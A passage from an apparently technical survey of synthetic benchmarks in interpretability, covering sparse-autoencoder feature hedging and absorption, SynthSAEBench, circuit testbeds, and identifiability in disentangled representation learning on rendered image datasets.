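For circuits, the natural lower baseline is a random circuit with as many edges as the proposed one. The overwritten network in the faithfulness formula is a weaker baseline because it contains no circuit. InterpBench and compiled transformers also make an oracle possible, since one can score the true circuit and check whether any other circuit scores higher on faithfulness.

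A model with random weights would be a poor control for a model organism because it cannot produce sentences and so has no behaviour to find. The original model, before anyone planted the behaviour, is a better control. If the planted behaviour is flattery and an auditing method reports it equally often in both models, the method's success on the organism is no better than a guess.

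## Simulators that share the method's assumptions

Even a benchmark with a sensible floor and ceiling can overstate how well a method works if the program that generates the data makes the same assumptions as the method. For example, a method that fits straight lines will do well on synthetic data scattered around a straight line. Its score shows that it fits lines correctly, but the score would be just as high if the real data followed a curve. The classic case is called the *inverse crime* in research on reconstructing causes from measured effects, such as the inside of a body from X-ray readings. It consists of simulating the measurements with the same numerical model that the reconstruction method then inverts.

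### What a sparse autoencoder takes for granted

The decoder of an SAE and the usual generator of synthetic activations both add up fixed directions with coefficients that are non-negative and mostly zero. A decoder with one direction per planted feature can therefore represent the data exactly, and the open question is whether training finds the right directions.

The standard sparsity penalty adds further assumptions. Minimizing the squared error plus the sum of the latents amounts to finding the most probable latent values under a model in which the noise is Gaussian and every latent independently follows the same exponential distribution. Synthetic data with independent, equally common features comes close to fitting this model, though training an SAE doesn't require believing it.

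Small toy datasets often have independent features. Elhage and colleagues drew every feature independently with the same probability, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to SAE experiments with fewer than ten independent features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used four orthogonal feature directions in a 50-dimensional space. The features fired independently, one on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made a single change, letting one of the rare features fire only when the common one did. The SAE no longer separated those two features, although the data were still sums of a few fixed directions.

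What goes wrong with related features depends on how many latents the SAE has for them.

### One latent for two features

Suppose that the direction $d_1$ stands for "animal" and $d_2$ for "dog". The two are orthogonal and have length 1. Text about a dog activates both and gives $a = d_1 + d_2$, while text about any other animal gives $a = d_1$. Dogs appear on 10% of inputs, other animals on 30%, and all other inputs are zero. The SAE has no bias and a single latent, which uses one direction for both encoding and decoding:

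$$w = \cos\theta\; d_1 + \sin\theta\; d_2$$

Its average squared error is

$$L(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

If the latent points exactly along "animal" ($\theta = 0$), it reconstructs other animals perfectly but misses the "dog" part of every dog, for an average error of 0.1. Turning it 17° towards "dog" raises the error on other animals from 0 to 0.084 but cuts the error on dogs from 1 to 0.445, and the average falls to 0.070. A latent that mixes the two features therefore has a lower loss than one that represents "animal" alone.

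In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) calculated the loss for the same probabilities and also found the minimum at a mixture. They call this mixing *feature hedging*. A sparsity penalty didn't remove it, because "dog" never appears without "animal", so leaning towards "dog" doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

They also trained one-latent SAEs on four kinds of data. In all four, $d_1$ fired on 25% of inputs, and only its relationship to $d_2$ changed:

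| Relationship | Chance of $d_2$ when $d_1$ fires | Chance of $d_2$ otherwise | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $d_1$ alone |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | $d_1$ plus some $d_2$ |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | $d_1$ plus some $d_2$, unless the penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | $d_1$ minus some $d_2$ |

This pattern arises because, with one latent and a free bias, minimizing the squared error comes close to finding the line that best fits the activations. The line tilts towards $d_2$ if the features tend to fire together and away from it if they tend to fire separately. For the hierarchical data, the best line's component along $d_2$ is a quarter of its component along $d_1$, which matches what the trained SAE learned.

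Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem for features that were merely correlated, whether positively or negatively. Hedging therefore results from having too few latents, which is probably normal for SAEs for language models.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by testing a prediction that an old latent should lose its share of a feature once that feature gets its own latent. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 new latents, and continued training. They also gave a copy without the new latents the same further training. They then measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, compared with movement along random directions. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero in the widest, with 65,536. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for web page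 style sheets was one for "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets, which is the kind of parent-child pair the toy data would predict.

### Two latents for a general and a specific feature

With one latent for "animal" and one for "dog", the SAE could represent both features correctly, but the sparsity penalty is lower if it doesn't. The 2024 study proves this for a family of solutions parameterized by $\delta$ between 0 and 1, in which the "animal" latent reads $d_1 - \delta d_2$ and writes $d_1$, and the "dog" latent reads $d_2$ and writes $d_2 + \delta d_1$.

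| Input | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other animal | 1 | 0 | $d_1$ |
| Dog | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. But with the probabilities used above, the average sum of the latents is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.5 - 0.1\,\delta$$

The penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs and the "dog" latent writes both directions. This is *feature absorption*. The proof lets the written directions have any length, but full absorption still lowers the sum from 0.5 to 0.44 if every direction must have length 1.

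In this example, explained variance is 1 and the SAE is sparser than the correct solution, so neither of the measures available on real models shows a problem. But comparing the SAE with the ground truth shows that the "dog" direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to the planted one, which lowers the MCC to 0.85, and that the "animal" latent has a recall of 0.75.

The proof doesn't show that training reaches such a solution, but the four-feature experiment does. Absorption can also be partial. When the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1. SynthSAEBench's F1 counts any positive value as firing, so it would miss this partial absorption.

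Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

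Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so changing the width can't fix both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but the smaller SAEs nested inside them are narrow, which causes hedging. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the 2025 study found a weighting of the nested SAEs at which the two errors nearly cancelled. When the children had different frequencies, no single weighting worked for all of them.

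Independent features can't reveal either problem once the SAE has a latent for each feature. In documented cases, SAEs recover the planted features perfectly from such toy data, but the same kind of SAE fails when the data is made slightly more realistic.

### The SynthSAEBench generator

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include the relationships that small toy models leave out. It generates each activation vector in five steps:

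1. Draw a Gaussian number $g_i$ for every feature, with some correlation between features. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its intended frequency and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This device, a Gaussian copula, lets the designer set frequencies and correlations separately.
2. Draw a strength for each firing feature from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5 and usually a much smaller spread.
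3. Switch off every child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent remain, keep one at random, much as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
4. Multiply each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength, relative to the parent's average.
5. Multiply each of the 16,384 directions by its feature's strength, add them up in the 768-dimensional space, and add a fixed bias.

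Intended frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, and range from 40% down to 0.05%. Step 3 removes many firings, so the generator compensates in advance. For example, if a child should appear on 3% of inputs and its parent on 30%, the generator initially draws the child at least 10% of the time. On average, 34 features are active per input.

The correlations in step 1 are weak, typically about 0.05 in size between two of the Gaussian numbers under the standard settings. If two features each fire on 5% of inputs, a correlation of this size means that when one fires, the other's chance of firing rises only to about 6%. In the hedging experiment with positive correlation, that chance doubled from 10% to 20%. In the later audit of SAE metrics, Chanin describes the roots of the trees and the features outside them as independent, which is nearly true. The benchmark's strong relationships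 are all inside the trees, which contain two thirds of the features.

| Assumption that suits an SAE | Small toy data | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed directions | Yes | Yes |
| Features fire independently | Often | Not within trees, nearly elsewhere |
| Features are equally common | Often | No |
| Directions are orthogonal | Often | No |
| Every feature can have its own latent | Often | Not at the recommended width |

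### What the benchmark found

The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the correct labels to train a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and the probes averaged 0.974.

Each probe multiplies the activation vector by one set of weights, adds a constant and applies a threshold, and an SAE's encoder does essentially the same for each latent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that an encoder of this form generally can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present when directions overlap. But the probes have the same limitation and still reach an average F1 of 0.974, so it can't account for most of the SAEs' shortfall. Training without labels must have failed to find weights that would have worked. The comparison is inexact because the SAE's F1 is averaged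 over latents and the probes' F1 is averaged over planted features.

The benchmark also reproduced several findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and SAEs did worse than supervised probes. Activating more latents raised recall and lowered precision. Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed about equally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models.

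The agreement is weaker evidence than that, because some of these patterns would appear on almost any data. Supervised methods usually beat unsupervised ones, and a detector that fires more often usually catches more true cases and more false ones. The Matryoshka result is more specific, but Matryoshka SAEs were designed for hierarchies and the benchmark contains many trees, so the generator shares an assumption with the winning method. The pattern also persisted when the researchers set the random correlations to zero, so it can't be evidence that the correlations are realistic. None of their variations removed the trees. Running the same comparison without trees would show how much of the Matryoshka lead depends on hierarchy. Whether the lead depends on the order of frequencies is a separate question.

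### Failure as a lower bound

SynthSAEBench still makes one large assumption that favors SAEs, which is that features are linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend it by calling the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs miss many of the benchmark's features even though all of them are directions by construction. So although non-linear features may contribute to an SAE's poor results on a language model, they can't be the whole explanation for the failures of SAEs.

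The paper goes further and places the bottleneck in the design and training of SAEs, "not in the representation hypothesis". That doesn't follow for language models, where the SAEs may be flawed and the hypothesis may also be wrong. An SAE that recovers linear features poorly might recover curved ones even less well.

Inferring that a method will fail on a language model because it fails on the benchmark also requires the language model to be at least as hard in whatever respect caused the failure. SynthSAEBench's linearity favours SAEs, but the benchmark could be harder than a real model in other ways.

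The training recipe is one possible cause. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench using settings from their own smaller experiment. They scored them by the average similarity between features and their closest matches:

| SAE | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

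Matryoshka came last here, although it had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs. With settings close to theirs, the *natural gradient flow* paper obtained an MCC of about 0.76 for Matryoshka and 0.73 for BatchTopK. The similarity measure used here isn't MCC, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Matryoshka's fall from first to last suggests that many of the low scores reflect the settings rather than the designs. A researcher who saw only these results could wrongly reject a good method.

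A setting can also be wrong because nobody knows the right value. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an earlier paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, describes a toy model with an average of 11 active features. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, and with an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were not. Researchers can match the true L0 on synthetic data, but they don't know it for a language model, so such failures are likely to be at least as common there.

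The shortage of latents also matters because it causes hedging, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard as part of the problem a better SAE should solve. That is reasonable if real SAEs have a similar shortage. But the shortage doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the *natural gradient flow* paper gave SAEs one latent for each of the 16,384 features and BatchTopK's MCC was still only about 0.53. That average includes the rarest features, which a narrower SAE can leave unmatched.

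The way SynthSAEBench arranges its feature directions is a more serious reason for doubt. It places them almost at random, without regard to which features fire together. A trained network may arrange them better, since Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to give correlated features orthogonal directions, which reduces interference where it would do the most harm. If language models do the same, an SAE that fails on the benchmark because of interference could do somewhat better on a real model.

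Failure on the benchmark is therefore good evidence against a method if it persists across reasonable training and generator settings, but success is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. *Natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, which beat every SAE it was compared with on SynthSAEBench, with an MCC of about 0.81. BeFOND treats each latent as either on or off, which suits the benchmark because its features fire at fairly constant strengths. The researchers also disabled step 4 of the generator, which made the strengths even more constant. Success was still not guaranteed, because BeFOND's statistical model assumes independent latents, and the trees violate that assumption. Stronger evidence for the method is that it also improved results on Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 0.827 on causal editing with 524,288 latents, against 0.748 for BatchTopK.

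### Features that are not single directions

The assumption that every feature is one direction is probably false for some language model features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025), which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite among other evidence, found the days of the week arranged in a circle. An SAE can give each day its own clearly labeled latent and reconstruct all seven exactly, with one latent active at a time. But the circular order, which a model could use to work out which day comes three days after Friday, would appear only in the angles between the latents' directions.

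A continuous quantity represented along a curve causes more trouble, because no finite set of latents can give every point its own direction. An SAE can keep using additional latents to cover the curve more finely, which improves reconstruction without finding anything new. In 2025, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath studied how SAEs scale when such curved features are present.

Another alternative comes from the attention mechanism. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. Such averages fill a polytope, a flat-sided region whose corners are the vectors. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed that representations inherit this shape, so a concept would correspond to a region or a corner rather than a direction of unlimited length.

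These findings and proposals make it hard to defend linearity as a universal rule, but they don't establish how much of a language model's activity is curved. SynthSAEBench leaves out little if most features are directions and a few dozen are circles, but if curvature is common, we could learn little about language models from even a perfect score. Shared linearity is so far only a possible failure in SynthSAEBench, because nobody has measured how much it inflates the scores.

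Curved features are easy to add to the generator but hard to score, because MCC needs a single planted direction for each match and a circle has no single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to extend their benchmark to curved features and polytopes, and they acknowledge that evaluating SAEs on curved features is difficult.

### Setting the generator from real models

Some of the generator's settings come from real models. For example, the typical length of the activation vectors matches a layer of Pythia-160m. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations between them, the amount of hierarchy or the degree of superposition.

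For superposition, not knowing the number of features matters less than one might expect. If $N$ directions point at random in $D$ dimensions, a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

This gives 0.16 for the benchmark. For Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, it gives 0.13 if there are a billion features and 0.11 if there are a million. The estimate changes little with $N$ but relies entirely on the assumption that directions are random.

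Correlation and hierarchy are harder to estimate. A researcher can train an SAE on a language model and count how often its latents fire together, but absorption can reverse the result. In the fully absorbed example, the "animal" latent fires only on animals other than dogs, and the "dog" latent fires only on dogs. The two never fire together, so the researcher would record them as mutually exclusive, even though every dog is an animal. A generator built from such counts would lack the hierarchy that caused the SAE to fail.

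Supervised probes avoid this problem for concepts that researchers can label. One could train probes on the model's activations for pairs such as "dog" and "animal", then estimate how often each concept is present with and without the other. The results would cover only concepts that someone thought of, and a probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use. Still, they would give a plausible range for the correlations, which the benchmark lacks. Absorption may offer another clue, because it makes what a latent reads differ from what it writes. The 2024 study suggests using this asymmetry to recover hierarchies, but warns that it might have other causes.

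Researchers could also choose the settings by matching results from language models. They have measured how absorption and hedging change with the width of an SAE on language models, so they could train SAEs of the same widths on synthetic data and adjust the trees and correlations until the curves agree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a similar way to compare whole theories of representation, which is to build a generator for each theory and see which one makes SAEs train as they do on language models. Several different generators might fit equally well. Reproducing a finding that was used to choose the settings also wouldn't confirm the benchmark, so some findings would have to be kept aside for testing.

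### Shared assumptions in circuit testbeds

Circuit testbeds can also share assumptions with the methods they test. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks in InterpBench using interchange interventions, which replace a component's activations with those from another input. Many methods for finding circuits make the same kind of replacement, and in InterpBench, training made the correct components respond to it. Such replacements may not separate components as cleanly in a language model.

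Compiled transformers favour a different group of methods, those that assume each feature has its own direction. Tracr makes that assumption true by construction because it represents features in separate coordinates.

Either match might inflate scores, but no one has tested this. For InterpBench, one could train a second set of networks with the same circuits but a different constraint, such as one on what happens when a component's activity is set to zero. If methods based on replacement lost their advantage on the new networks, part of their original score would have come from using the same intervention as the training procedure.

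## Disentangled representation learning on synthetic images

Earlier research on disentangled representations also tried to recover known factors from generated data, and much of its methods' success came from an unplanned match between the generator and the method. This research assumes that an image depends on a few underlying factors, such as an object's size, its color and the camera angle. A network receives only the images and encodes each one as a short list of numbers, called latents. The representation is disentangled if each latent changes with one factor and not with the others.

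Photographs don't come labeled with their factors, so researchers rendered images with a program. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) calls dSprites the most commonly used of these datasets. Its 737,280 small images show a square, an ellipse or a heart in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. Shapes3D has 480,000 images of an object in a room. The object's shape, size and color vary, as do the colors of the floor and wall and the viewing angle. Both datasets contain every combination of values once, so the factors are exactly independent.

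### Variational autoencoders and a recovery metric

Most of the methods are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an SAE, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, training minimizes

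$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

The second term is zero when every latent has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, in which case the latents carry no information about the image. The term therefore penalizes the latents for carrying information. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a β-VAE usually uses a higher value. Other variants, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty for statistical dependence between latents.

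A widely used measure of success is the mutual information gap (MIG). For $K$ factors $w_k$ and latents $z_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(w_k)} \Big( I(z_{j_k}; w_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(z_j; w_k) \Big)$$

$H(w_k)$ is the factor's entropy, the number of bits it takes to specify its value. $I(z_j; w_k)$ is the number of those bits that latent $j$ reveals, and $j_k$ is the latent that reveals the most. Suppose an object has one of four equally common colors, so specifying the color takes 2 bits. If one latent reveals 1.8 bits and the next most informative reveals 0.2, color contributes (1.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8 to the average. If the top two latents each reveal 1.5 bits, color contributes 0.

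MIG can miss entanglement, because a single latent that fully revealed both color and size would earn a perfect score for each factor. Another metric, DCI disentanglement, detects this by training classifiers to predict every factor from all the latents and checking whether each latent matters for only one factor.

### Why images alone cannot settle the answer

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the task is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that size $s$ and color $c$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors:

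$$u = \frac{s + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is a 45° rotation. Rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two independent standard normals, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normals. A decoder that starts from $u$ and $v$ can rotate them back before drawing and produce the same images with the same frequencies. Nobody can tell from the images alone which pair generated them, yet a latent that matches $u$ mixes size and color.

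For other continuous distributions, the proof reshapes each factor separately into a standard normal, applies one of infinitely many rotations that mix all the factors, and then reverses the reshaping. A similar construction works for discrete factors. If $a$ and $b$ are independent fair coin flips, then so are $a$ and "whether $a$ equals $b$", and the two pairs carry the same information.

The planted factors are therefore not identifiable from the images. Locatello and colleagues point out that a method may still succeed on some datasets. It may be biased toward certain solutions, and the data may happen to match that bias. Its success then depends on this match, and someone has to check whether it holds for other data.

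### Twelve thousand trained models

The same paper measured how reliably existing methods worked. The researchers trained 12,600 models, using six methods, six regularization strengths (for a β-VAE, the value of $\beta$) and seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which often let a run with a poor setting beat a run with a good one.

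Researchers could not reliably recognize a good run from reconstruction error or other quantities that need no labels. Good settings also did not transfer well between datasets. When Locatello and colleagues chose the setting with the highest score and retrained with a new seed, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the metric changed too. Someone with only unlabelled images has to choose settings using another dataset, so only the two lower figures apply.

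### The accident that made β-VAEs work

β-VAEs still found the factors far more often than arbitrary rotations would. This was puzzling, because the general VAE objective is indifferent to rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the preference to the noise. Encoders in practice add noise to each latent independently, probably because this makes the computation easier, and that choice breaks the symmetry.

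Their small example has a decoder that turns two latents into three numbers. Moving the first latent by one unit moves the output by a squared distance of 50, and moving the second moves it by 3. Noise in the latents therefore adds an average error of

$$50\,\sigma_1^2 + 3\,\sigma_2^2$$

The VAE can't remove the noise, because the term $-\log \sigma_j^2$ penalizes small $\sigma_j$. For a given total penalty, the product $\sigma_1 \sigma_2$ is fixed. If it is 1, the lowest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$, reached by putting less noise on the more influential latent. If the latents are rotated by 45° and the decoder compensates, the two squared distances become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to $2\sqrt{30.5 \times 22.5} \approx 52.4$. Both versions can produce the same outputs, but noise causes more than twice as much error in the rotated one.

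The loss is lowest when the latents have very unequal effects and move the output in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. A β-VAE does roughly the same thing near each image. For non-linear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved only that the directions should be perpendicular, so the rest of the comparison with PCA is less rigorous.

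An experiment supports the explanation. Allowing correlated noise, which restores the symmetry, lowered the disentanglement score on dSprites from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder with no noise scored 0.09.

If this is right, β-VAEs recover the factors when the factors happen to lie along local principal directions. Variance reveals the ground truth here, much as it did in simulated causal graphs.

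### Small changes that keep the factors

The same group tested this by altering the datasets. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a β-VAE several times and kept the most and the least disentangled results.
2. They trained another network to make small pixel changes that depend on an image's factor values. Its goal was to make images easier to rebuild from the entangled latents and harder to rebuild from the disentangled ones.
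3. They applied the changes to the whole dataset and trained every method on it from scratch.

Each image still shows the same object in the same place, so the correct answer is unchanged. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size instead. The average MIG over ten seeds on Shapes3D was:

| Method | Original | Modified | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
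| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All the VAEs did much worse on the modified images, but noise didn't harm them. PCL, which isn't a VAE and learns from how factors change over time, was unaffected. SlowVAE also uses changes over time, and its factors are proven to be identifiable under certain assumptions. Its score still collapsed, which suggests it relied on the same accident as the other VAEs rather than on the structure described in the proof.

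The results on dSprites are less clear. The targeted changes lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but noise alone lowered it to 0.14, and noise lowered FactorVAE's score more than the targeted changes did.

Standardizing the variables in causal discovery was a similar change, since it removed a clue without altering the causal graph. But Zietlow and colleagues optimized their changes specifically to make β-VAEs fail. Their experiment is strong evidence about what these methods depend on, but provides little evidence about how often they would fail on natural images. The researchers leave open whether real images have the structure that helps these methods.

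### Correlated factors

Rendering every combination of factor values makes the factors independent, which real factors seldom are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of height and foot length. A standard VAE assumes independent latents, so if one latent encoded height and another encoded foot length, the model would give too much probability to tall people with tiny feet. The paper proves that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent latents can match such data perfectly only if its latents mix the correlated factors. A disentangled model therefore fits the data worse than entangled ones do, whereas in Locatello and colleagues' theorem it fits as well as infinitely many entangled ones.

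Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on datasets in which they correlated one pair of factors. In one version of Shapes3D, the pair was object size and viewing angle. For this pair, their measure of how hard two factors are to separate rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. For other pairs, it stayed at about 0.09. The increases were smaller on dSprites (0.11 to 0.17) and on a set of robot-arm images (0.16 to 0.20).

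In models trained on strongly correlated factors, one latent typically followed the line along which both factors increase together, and another captured deviations from that line. PCA would find the same two directions. Metrics that average over all the factors did not reveal this entanglement, because most pairs of factors were unaffected.

A linear correction to the two affected latents, using labels for only 100 images, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. The correction can fail when the factors have no natural order, as with colors, or when more than two latents are mixed.

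### Realistic images

To get closer to real data, *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* introduces MPI3D, a dataset of over a million photographs of 3D-printed objects held by a robot arm. The photographs cover every combination of seven factors, and each has a matching realistic rendering and a simplified one.

Networks trained on the renderings did poorly on the photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that β-TCVAE scored 0.58 on another recovery metric when trained and tested on simulated images, 0.58 when trained and tested on photographs, and 0.36 when trained on simulated images and tested on photographs. Photographs were therefore no obstacle in themselves, but the representation learned from simulated images transferred poorly to them.

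Choices of method and settings transferred better. The best choice on the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, and the best choice on the simplified renderings did so 78% of the time. However, MPI3D changes only whether the images are rendered or photographed. Its factors are still independent, and the lighting is uniform.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) also used factors that are not independent. They simulated a robot finger that moves around a cube and can hide parts of it. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations of factor values never occur. Among 1,080 β-VAEs, those trained on images alone learned entangled representations. They changed resolution, occlusion, correlation and network size at once, so the results don't show which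 was responsible.

### Pairs of images and added assumptions

The other β-VAEs in that study did far better because they were trained on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, with no label for which factor it was. Of these models, 29% scored above 0.99 on DCI disentanglement.

Such pairs, a form of *weak supervision*, rule out rotations. If only an object's size changes between two images, a disentangled network can represent the change with one latent, but a network with rotated latents has to change several. During training, the method from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) compares the latents for the two images, estimates which ones have not changed, and averages those so that both images share them. Träuble and colleagues found that this often gave perfect DCI scores even on strongly correlated data. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with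 Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of which kinds of weak supervision are sufficient for disentanglement, covering labels for some factors, pairs that share a factor, and rankings of two images by one factor.

The hints come from the generator, which produces each image from known factors. In natural data, neighboring video frames are the obvious substitute, but several factors may change between them.

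Theorists also looked for assumptions that would make the factors identifiable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) explains that one can restrict the function that turns factors into data, for instance by making it linear, or constrain how the factors are distributed. Some later results rely on sparsity. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reviews several of these, including a proof by Moran and colleagues for VAEs with a sparse decoder, in which each latent affects only some of the outputs. The collapse of SlowVAE is a reason for caution about all such results, because a proof that the right answer is unique does not show that a trained network found it for the reason the proof gives.

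### Which lessons apply to sparse autoencoders

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compares SAEs with disentangled representation learning because SAEs trained twice on the same activations can also end up with different latents. A small difference in MCC between two SAE designs therefore means little unless it exceeds the variation between runs of the same design with different seeds.

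The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because they already assume linearity and sparsity, the kinds of assumption that can restore identifiability. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, equal frequency and equal strength, and never occur together. If the latent directions were rotated by 45°, representing each active input would take two latents instead of one. For one of the features, one of those latents would also have to be negative, which is impossible with ReLU. The sparsity penalty thus favors the planted directions. PCA would return the rotated ones, because the two features are negatively correlated. But a sparsity penalty can also favor misleading solutions, as feature absorption shows.

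SAEs also usually have more latents than the activation space has dimensions, whereas Locatello and colleagues' VAEs had only ten latents. This mostly rules out the principal-component shortcut in SynthSAEBench, which has far too many features for all of them to be perpendicular, as principal components are. The first few principal components could still resemble the most frequent features, which contribute the most variance. Scoring the components with MCC would measure this resemblance. The extra latents create another ambiguity, because different small groups of latents can add up to nearly the same vector.

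They also make some of the old metrics unsuitable. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of two language models. Most latents responded to only one of these concepts, but fully capturing a concept generally took about ten latents. MIG would give such an SAE a low score even if every latent responded to only one concept, because the two best latents for a concept would be about equally informative about it.

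The same study included an SAE variant that learns from the differences between the activations for two inputs, which is close to weak supervision with image pairs. Its recovery scores stayed stable when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data. Supervised probes scored higher over most of the correlation range, but their scores began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5.

Unlike pixels, activations feed into the rest of a network, so interpretability researchers can test a latent by steering with it and observing what changes. Mueller and colleagues did this with latents that had looked well separated. Steering the models with the best latent for one concept often changed other concepts too, which no recovery metric from the image literature would have revealed.

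The experiment by Zietlow and colleagues has no counterpart yet in SAE testbeds, so SAEs might also benefit from some unnoticed structure in synthetic activations. To test this, one could train an SAE on SynthSAEBench several times, keep the runs with the best and worst MCC, and look for small changes to the activations that favor the worst run. The changes would have to be uncorrelated with the strength of every planted feature, because otherwise they could change the correct answer. For example, adding a little of $d_2$ to every activation that contains $d_1$ changes the direction of the first feature, whereas a slightly altered picture of a red cube still shows a red cube. If the uncorrelated changes lowered MCC much more than random noise of the same size did, the original scores depended on something besides the planted directions.

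## Planted features that have more than one correct decomposition

Sparsity rules out most of the rotations behind the disentanglement theorem, but several sparse decompositions can still fit the same data equally well. A metric that counts only the planted one as correct can then penalize a valid decomposition, or reward a method just because its biases match the programmer's choice.

### Two colors and two shapes

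Suppose every input is a blue or red square or circle, and the four combinations are equally common. The generator plants four orthogonal directions of length 1, one for each color and shape, and adds the two that apply. An SAE with four latents could learn these directions. It could also learn one direction per combination, such as

$$w_{\text{blue square}} = \frac{d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

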